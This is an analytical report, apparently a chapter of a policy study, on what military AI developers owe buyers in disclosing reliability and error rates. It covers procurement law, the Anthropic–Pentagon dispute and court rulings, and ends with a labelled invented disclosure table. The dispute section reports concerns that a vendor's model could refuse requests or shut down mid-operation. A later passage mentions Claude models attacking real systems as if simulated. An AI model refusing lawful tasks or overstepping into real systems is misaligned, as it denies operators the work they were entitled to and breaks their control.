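Leaving something out can also make a claim false. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a mental-health clinic with unqualified staff, the Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes what the supplier provided but omits a breach that makes the description misleading. The omission must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay, and the Court called this standard demanding. A requirement can be material even if the contract doesn't state it. Any supplier would realise, for instance, that a buyer of guns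 cares whether they shoot.

Whether a developer commits fraud by not disclosing poor recall probably depends on what the contract requires and what the developer says. Suppose a contract requires 90% recall in snow, and the developer bills for the software knowing that it reaches 60%. That is a false claim if the shortfall is material. If the contract requires 90% recall without mentioning weather, and the developer reports 90% after removing the snow images from the test, the report looks like a misleading half-truth. If the contract doesn't mention recall, the developer makes no statement about it, and the bill just lists software licences, the omission probably isn't fraud, however useful the figure would have been.

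Materiality could be hard to prove for military AI. If officials know about a breach and keep paying, that is strong evidence that the breach didn't matter to them. A developer could also cite the Pentagon's strategy, which ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment" (see Section 5), to argue that a worse error rate would not have stopped the purchase.

A second remedy covers defects that the buyer finds after accepting a product. Under the standard federal clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except in cases of latent defects, fraud or gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found.

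This exception is narrow for learned software. If the buyer could easily have tried the software on pictures of snow, its failure there may not count as latent. If the software fails because the enemy starts using new camouflage nets a month after delivery, it had no defect at acceptance. A hidden function that only a rare input triggers is more likely to count as latent (see Section 6). The rule still gives developers a reason to disclose, because a buyer that accepts software after reading that it fails in snow can hardly claim the failure was hidden.

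### What contracts have asked for

Developers have no general duty to disclose, so the contract largely determines what the buyer is entitled to know. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 federal AI projects, including Maven, and 44 related contracts and agreements. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the auditors that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly. The officials then found that they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements for the models before awarding follow-on contracts.

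Maven officials also struggled to decide which rights to data and intellectual property they needed. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers on the subject, but still wanted more training. A buyer without the right to see a developer's test data, or to pass its own results to another supplier, may be unable to check a claim even when it suspects a problem.

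What the law requires also depends on the type of agreement. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. GAO notes that such agreements give companies more flexibility but can reduce accountability and transparency. They are generally not subject to the federal purchasing regulation, which contains the standard clause on latent defects, so they would include a similar clause only if the parties added one. The False Claims Act applies whichever type of agreement is used.

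Buyers can lose information too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and its staff expected accuracy problems in regions unlike those in the training images. They told the vendor but didn't document the problems, so staff using the same contract elsewhere in the country might never have learned of them. None of the four agencies auditors examined in depth required officials to record such lessons. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

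### The purchasing rules and their military exemption

The main federal rules for buying AI are in a memorandum from the White House budget office, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It tells agencies to look for demonstrations in conditions close to real use and to track performance after purchase. Agencies should also test products on data that the vendor can't access, according to GAO's summary. The memorandum only encourages agencies to obtain documentation "where appropriate". A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, calls for more documentation when an agency buys a language model, including a model card or system card from the vendor.

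The 2025 memorandum binds agencies, which must then put its terms into their contracts. It does not apply to AI acquired as a component of a national security system. The legal definition of such systems covers intelligence work, the command and control of forces, and equipment that is part of a weapon, but excludes routine administration such as payroll. The Pentagon must therefore follow the memorandum when it buys a chatbot for its payroll office, but not when it buys a model for targeting. The executive order behind the second memorandum also told the budget office to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. The Pentagon can still ask for the same documents when it makes an exempt purchase.

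On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a separate policy for AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to write the policy, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such AI. If agencies use these methods, developers' figures could be easier to compare.

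The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, which it defines, much as Section 1 does, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It places this duty on agencies and doesn't mention developers' test results. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. In practice, a developer would have to report significant changes to its model, but not errors in a model that stays the same.

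The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Those policies include reliable AI and the supply of the most advanced models "without delay". A company that reports a weakness supports the reliability policy, but if it holds a model back because of that weakness, it might be accused of obstructing supply. The dispute over the contract term "any lawful use" involves the same tension (see the next section). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the memorandum's policies will probably become contract requirements, which would then bind developers.

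### Directive 3000.09 and the defence authorisation acts

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, also binds only the Pentagon's own military departments, commands and agencies. It calls for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to review some of them before development and again before use. Those officials may need a developer's data to complete a review, but the directive does not require the developer to volunteer it. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a platform that advises staff, such as Maven, may fall outside it.

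Outsiders can't easily tell how well these reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. The June memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect troops and allies if the new text compressed testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the update was still pending in July.

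Congress can add duties through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to produce a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. This requirement applies to the department, though the framework could lead it to ask developers for more evidence. Another provision calls for security standards that would apply to AI contractors through purchasing rules. The standards would mainly protect models from theft and tampering, so a developer could comply fully without reporting error rates.

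### Weapons reviews and European rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places a duty on states rather than on developers. A member state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and many other states have joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews of the Pentagon's own weapons.

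A lawyer can't do an Article 36 review properly without information about reliability. To judge whether a weapon can distinguish a troop carrier from a bus, the lawyer needs its false-positive rate in the conditions where the army will use it, and the developer may be the only one with relevant figures. But Article 36 doesn't require the developer to provide them or the state to publish its conclusions. States also disagree about how far the duty to review extends to decision-support software. If a developer retrains a model every few months, it's also unclear when an approved weapon becomes a new one.

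Britain has a more detailed policy in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It sets out how defence teams should manage the risks of AI from design to retirement, and covers testing, documentation and the naming of responsible people. It is an internal ministry instruction rather than an act of Parliament, so a supplier has to follow it only as far as the supplier's contract requires.

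The European Union's AI Act binds developers, but it excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is a ministry or a private company. If someone later uses a military system for civilian work, such as policing, the act can apply to that use.

General-purpose models make the boundary less clear. A company that sells such a model in the EU must give firms that build it into their products enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, with some exceptions for open-source models. A firm making hospital software can rely on that duty, but a firm making only targeting software may have to negotiate for the same information, even if both use the same model.

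## What happened when Anthropic told the Pentagon its model was not reliable enough?

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it considered current models too unreliable for the job. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. One court has struck that decision down and another has upheld it, under different laws.

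### Two limits and one contract term

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", and the Pentagon worked within those limits for about two years. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept the two above, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which later heard Anthropic's lawsuit.

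On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Under that term, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows. The order was part of the AI strategy described in Section 5.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. His technical worry about surveillance was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he explained the proposed limits in detail and said they came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude if it wanted a different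 supplier.

### From a meeting to a blacklist

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

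Two days later, Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that order. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

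Michael then set out the risks in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached a deal. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### A technical claim, a principle and a restriction

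Amodei's statement contained two different arguments. The technical one was that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Tests could disprove this, and it may stop being true as models improve. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His claim was about general-purpose models like Claude, so it doesn't settle whether narrower software, such as the Patriot system's auto-fire mode, is reliable enough for its own task.

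Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, arguing that it is incompatible with democratic values. No test result could resolve this objection, and a more accurate model would make such surveillance more effective. Anthropic also told the court that giving up limits it considered essential would contradict its founding values.

The contractual restriction prohibited a use regardless of test results, and Amodei's statement gave no error rate at which Anthropic would lift it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing it (see Section 6). A developer can warn a buyer about a weakness and let the buyer decide, or it can forbid a use without claiming that the product would fail. Anthropic issued a warning and forbade the use at the same time, so the Pentagon received the warning about reliability as part of a negotiating position.

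### How much evidence did Anthropic publish?

Amodei's statement contains no test results, error rates or examples of failures. He told Michael that Anthropic's view was based on Claude's training and testing, but the court's account of the emails includes no results. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has no heading on targeting (see Section 6). Readers cannot tell from these documents how often Claude would choose the wrong target, or whether Anthropic ever measured it.

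Published research makes Anthropic's claim plausible. Claude models have given inconsistent advice on escalation and have attacked real computer systems as if they were simulated (see Section 3). Either weakness would be alarming in a weapon, but neither result comes from a test of a weapon.

Anthropic could have produced stronger evidence fairly easily, because it takes much less testing to show that a system is unreliable than to show that it is reliable (see Section 5). If a model had picked the wrong target in 5 of 100 independent simulated engagements, for example, Anthropic could have been 95% confident that the true error rate in such simulations was at least about 2%. Anthropic would have had to invent the scenarios, since it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, but even a rough test would have given both sides results to examine.

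In the court's account of the negotiations, neither Hegseth nor Michael argued that Claude was reliable enough. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability. Buyers normally expect evidence that a weapon works before they use it, so the lack of reliability figures from Anthropic was no reason to assume that Claude would be safe in a weapon. But without those figures, the company's warning was easier to dismiss as a matter of values.

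### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier having a say in how the country fights. Voters elect the president and Congress makes the laws, but company executives don't answer to voters or Congress in the same way. If each supplier could add its own limits, a commander's lawful options would depend on which firm had won the contract. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, so from the Pentagon's point of view he was asking for an exception to his own rule.

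Officials could also argue that the restriction was unnecessary. "Any lawful use" doesn't permit an unlawful weapon, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from combatants. The Pentagon also reviews autonomous weapons itself under Directive 3000.09 (see Section 7). This argument is good if the reviews are thorough, but the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can change.

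A supplier's limits might also hinder troops during an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. It would be absurd for a crew facing incoming missiles to have to phone a software company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more broadly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

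Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to this use.

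In court, the government's lawyers stopped relying on Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. They argued instead that the company could build unwanted behaviour into the next version (see Section 6), for instance by training it to refuse certain requests.

Testing would probably catch frequent refusals but miss rare ones, so the Pentagon has reason to care about a supplier's intentions. But every developer retrains its models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

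### The California ruling

Hegseth had used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The California case concerned Section 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he had considered milder measures, as the law requires. For example, the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, with Anthropic's help.

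Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Over two years under the same restrictions, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a security clearance and consistently praised its work. Officials also kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

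### The D.C. Circuit ruling and the dissent

The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

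On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law covers acts that "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, as explained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks could qualify as a risk even if it means well.

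According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Judge Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

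The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The decision therefore doesn't allow the government to punish a developer just for saying that a model is unreliable.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
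| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Conduct covered | Covert subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, because Anthropic responded later |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts can be right about what the statutes mean. Their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because Anthropic rejected the contract term or because it criticised the Pentagon, since Anthropic did both in the same public statement. Lin, however, cited a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed.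 She took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company, and if so, the refusal can't fully explain the government's action.

Henderson argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, so it doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading has the advantage of recognising that a model's failure harms troops just as much when the contractor acted on principle as when it acted maliciously.

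On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

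### What the rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He had just lost the business to a competitor, which may have biased his opinion.

If a safety layer is software that blocks certain outputs, it could in principle do more than Anthropic's written ban by stopping a prohibited use as it happens. Its value depends on who can switch it off and how often it misses a prohibited use. It could also cause the problem that worried the D.C. majority by blocking a legitimate request during an operation.

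Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so it applies to Google and xAI as well as OpenAI. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed safeguards against the two disputed uses. A supplier that accepts the term gives up the right to forbid a lawful use, but it doesn't claim that its model is fit for every such use, and it could still give the Pentagon a list of tasks at which the model fails.

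Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns is weak evidence about their models. The vendors may have found no problem, not looked for one, or told someone below Hegseth. Some of their staff clearly had concerns, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Does the episode discourage candour?

A developer could find the record fairly reassuring. Amodei discussed failure modes with Michael for weeks, and the talks stayed respectful. Hegseth didn't object to hearing about the weaknesses. The threat of a designation came only after the dispute became public and Anthropic held to its restrictions. A company that reported its error rates privately and accepted the contract term might suffer no penalty.

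Even so, a company would have reasons to say less. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that raising a concern will start a dispute that costs it $2 billion. The expected cost is $100 million, half the maximum value of the agreement Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in 2025. The company would gain little by raising the concern, because people harmed in combat can rarely sue (see Section 7). Hegseth had also made clear that he valued the other vendors' silence.

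The dispute over the Maduro operation could discourage engineers at other firms from asking, even privately, whether a model can handle a mission. Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the Anthropic executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the legality of the operation, but Michael counted the executive's question against the company anyway.

An honest description of a model's limits could also support the case for excluding it. At oral argument in May, Judge Katsas said, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both treated unpredictability as a reason to defer to the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor. As Anthropic argued, it is at least as good a reason to keep such a model out of an autonomous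 weapon. It also applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. If only the developer that mentions unpredictability suffers for it, other developers have less reason to measure how unpredictable their own models are.

Public disclosure is probably most at risk. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the court in California that the government's actions threatened professional debate among the people who best understand the technology's dangers. These are predictions, mostly from people who sided with Anthropic, and nobody has yet measured whether developers are telling the Pentagon less. This would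 be hard to detect from outside because there is no record of a warning that a company decides not to give.

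## What should developers disclose, and to whom?

A developer can lose a contract by admitting its model's weaknesses, and usually loses little by staying silent (see Sections 7 and 8). One remedy is to require every developer to disclose the same kinds of information, so that no firm loses business by being the only one to admit a weakness.

### The argument for a duty

Supporters of a duty to disclose can argue that developers know things about their software's errors that a buyer can't learn cheaply, that the people in danger didn't choose the software, and that competition and lawsuits rarely punish a developer for keeping quiet. Each claim is partly true.

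A developer whose training images include hardly any snow can say so in one sentence. A buyer who has to find out alone might test 50 images of launchers in each of 60 combinations of weather, sensor and terrain, or 3,000 images in all, and pictures of enemy launchers in snow may be hard to get. But the developer lacks some information too. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude (see Section 6), so a disclosure duty on the developer alone would miss errors that come from an integrator's search tool or a buyer's old database.

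The Pentagon has already tried asking for information without requiring it. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, gave vendors guidelines with worksheets that included questions about how they evaluated performance. When the unit reviewed the results in 2022, it found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked (Toh and Ayoub 2026, *The Business of Military AI*, Brennan Center for Justice). It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. The unit removed the guidelines from its website in 2025.

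The second claim, about people who had no choice, covers more than civilians in a war zone. An American intelligence programme called SKYNET analysed phone records in Pakistan and wrongly identified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled to areas with known terrorist activity. The claim also covers soldiers, who don't choose their software. Janssens and Middeldorp add that an officer could face a military court over an error that began with a manipulated test, and have no way of showing where the error began.

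The people put at risk by AI weapons software have no choice about its use, but the same is true of artillery shells, and governments are supposed to look after these people's interests when they buy weapons. Their lack of choice therefore doesn't prove that a developer owes anyone a disclosure, but it is a better argument against letting the buyer waive one. A procurement officer in a hurry might agree to ask fewer questions in return for faster delivery, and other people would bear the risk.

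Competition works fairly well when everyone can see a failure. American start-ups sent Ukraine AI-powered drones that fell short of their advertised ranges and were easy to jam, and Ukraine has relied on them only to a limited extent. But even visible failures can take years to correct. By 2023 the US Army's programme for an augmented-reality headset from Microsoft had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. Another company, Anduril, took over the programme in 2025. Failures in targeting software can be harder to notice than a headset that makes soldiers ill, because a headquarters may not know that its software missed a launcher until the launcher fires.

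Courts do little to fill that gap, because people harmed in combat can rarely sue (see Section 7). The case for a duty to disclose is therefore strongest for errors that users can't see.

In the United States, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 already requires some contractors to disclose their cost data when competition is weak, and to certify that the data are "accurate, complete and current". The government can adjust the price if they aren't. A duty to disclose error rates could work in much the same way.

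The act also shows how exemptions can weaken a disclosure duty. Toh and Ayoub report that TransDigm, a spare-parts seller, avoided certifying its costs on 95% of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 by keeping the contracts small. Congress also exempted commercial products, and the Pentagon has applied that exemption to Maven licences. If a duty to disclose error rates had the same exemption, it would not cover Maven, the best-known targeting platform in the US armed forces.

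### What the current proposals would require

In 2024, the White House issued guidance telling national-security agencies to deal with AI's "possible failure modes". Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls a testing framework in the annual defence bill "threadbare" by comparison. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed new rules.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. The bill would require the Pentagon, before using AI to support lethal targeting, to test it realistically, document its "known limitations, failure modes, and assumptions", and train the responsible decision-makers on them. This part of the bill doesn't require the developer to supply anything, so the Pentagon could document only what it had discovered itself or negotiated to receive.

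Another part of Gillibrand's bill would bind companies, but only those that supply frontier models, which are large models the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". They would have to report such behaviour only if they hadn't already disclosed it, which gives them a good reason to disclose weaknesses before the sale. The maker of a small launcher detector probably wouldn't have to make these reports, because its product isn't a frontier model.

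Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced six days later, covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets. It would also place its duties on the Pentagon, which would have to ensure that its cleared staff can audit the technology and data sources, and that operators receive prompt feedback on the quality of the data behind an output. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff wrongly expected Maven to provide similar feedback (see Section 4), but a platform like Maven may not count as a weapon system under the bill.

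Representative Janelle Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which she offered to the House defence bill in June, would put a much broader duty on companies. The Pentagon couldn't buy anything that uses AI until the contractor submitted a machine-readable "bill of materials" giving the origin of the training data, the version and change history of each model, and performance measures "such as accuracy and latency". The contractor would have to supply an updated list within 48 hours of a request. But the contractor could apparently comply by giving a single overall accuracy figure, which can hide a failure in snow.

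The researchers Janssens and Middeldorp also propose that anyone who markets a machine-learning product should register its research design in advance (see Section 5). They want developers to explain why they chose their data, what errors the data may contain and how they cleaned it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two tests for deciding which systems need extra oversight. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar conditions. It must also contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. The same tests would work well for deciding which systems a duty to disclose should cover. They would include Maven and a small launcher detector but leave out a payroll chatbot, which Bynum's amendment would cover.

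Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems. They report that industry leaders have instead asked to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software enough. Self-certification would be quick, and vendors know their own products best, but American regulators gave Boeing a similar role, and experts believe this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. A commander could learn from a certificate only that the vendor was satisfied, so it would be much more useful with the test results attached.

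The table compares how the main proposals would work for a launcher detector that does worse in snow.

| Proposal | Who must act | Would the buyer learn about the snow problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill, documentation | Pentagon | If its own tests include snow or the developer tells it |
| Gillibrand's bill, incident reports | Suppliers of frontier models | Probably not, since the detector isn't a frontier model |
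| Schiff's bill | Pentagon | If its tests or audits cover snow |
| Bynum's amendment | Any contractor selling AI | Only if the contractor breaks down its accuracy figures |
| Registration, from Janssens and Middeldorp | Anyone marketing the product | Probably, if the plan lists the weather in the data |
| Data rights, from Toh and Ayoub | Pentagon | If it uses the rights to run an audit |
| Self-certification | Developer | Only if the certificate includes results |

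Other bills mostly limit how the Pentagon uses AI. The draft annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported on 16 June would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive a restriction on autonomous weapons only after certifying that the risk of failure was acceptable, Quiver Quantitative reports. Commanders and the secretary would need error rates to make these judgements well.

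Senator Jerry Moran's bill would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS. The bill is general and aimed at dangers such as models that evade human control, rather than at software that misidentifies targets.

### What a disclosure should contain

A useful disclosure begins with the intended and excluded uses, because buyers tend to find new uses for software they already own. An army might buy a detector to help analysts and later connect it to a weapon. The developer can forbid this, as Anthropic did, or state that it has no evidence that the detector works for that purpose and leave the decision to the buyer.

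The section on training data should give the number of images from each set of conditions. Bynum's amendment calls for the data's origin, licence and processing history, which would help the Pentagon trace a poisoned dataset. But a dataset with complete records of all three can still lack images taken in snow.

Error rates need the same breakdown, since an average can hide a serious weakness. The developer should also give the number of trials and the range in which the true rate probably lies. Otherwise, a result from 60 launchers looks as reliable as one from 6,000. The disclosure should also compare the software's confidence scores with how often it was right in each set of conditions, so that officers don't treat a score of "90%" as a guarantee.

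Known triggers of failure are specific things that cause the software to make errors, such as a crane that looks like a launcher. If the developer doesn't list them, every new analyst has to discover them again.

The list of what the developer did not test may be the most valuable part of the disclosure, because users easily assume that anything left unmentioned was checked. The list also weakens the incentive to avoid testing. Under *Boyle*'s warning condition, a developer can benefit from not knowing about a defect (see Section 7), but it would find it harder to sell a detector to a northern army if the list showed that the detector had not been tested in snow.

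Buyers need a list of changes with every new version, because an update can fix one weakness and create another. Schiff's bill would require a new review after a material change in a weapon's algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The developer knows when the algorithms change, and the buyer will usually know about the other changes sooner, so each has to tell the other.

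After delivery, both the developer and the military should report incidents. If one headquarters reports that the detector mislabels fuel tankers, the developer can warn the others. Schiff's bill would help by creating a central record of failures and unintended behaviour. Gillibrand's bill would send companies' reports to several Pentagon offices, including those responsible for procurement and cybersecurity. It doesn't name the units that use the model as recipients, though the secretary could add them.

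### A disclosure for an invented launcher detector

The product and all the figures below are invented. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat each vehicle as an independent trial.

| Line | Entry for launcher detector, version 3.2 (invented) | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Marks possible missile launchers in daylight satellite images for an analyst to check | Whether to buy it |
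| Excluded uses | Firing without human approval; confirming that an area has no launchers | Whether to connect it to a weapon or rely on it to plan a safe route |
| Training data | 12,000 images: 11,400 of summer desert, 360 of farmland, 240 of snow. Two sensors, up to 30 degrees from overhead | Which conditions the buyer tests first |
| Errors in summer desert | Found 360 of 400 launchers (90%, range 87–93%). Mislabelled 100 of 5,000 other vehicles (2%, range 1.6–2.4%). Images from 40 satellite passes | How many analysts to assign |
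| Errors in snow | Found 42 of 60 launchers (70%, range 57–80%). Mislabelled 30 of 600 other vehicles (5%, range 3.5–7%). Images from three satellite passes | Whether to use it in winter, and whether to require a second sensor |
| Confidence scores | Of the labels marked 90% or higher, 279 of 300 were right in desert and 26 of 40 in snow | Whether analysts may check high-scoring labels less carefully |
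| Known triggers | Crane lorries and fuel tankers cause most false labels. Camouflage nets hide launchers | What to teach analysts |
| Not tested | Night, rain, cities, decoys, other sensors | Where to forbid its use or run new tests |
| Changes since version 3.1 | Added 2,000 desert images. Launchers found in desert rose from 344 to 360 of 400, and in snow fell from 45 to 42 of 60 | Whether to install the update before winter |
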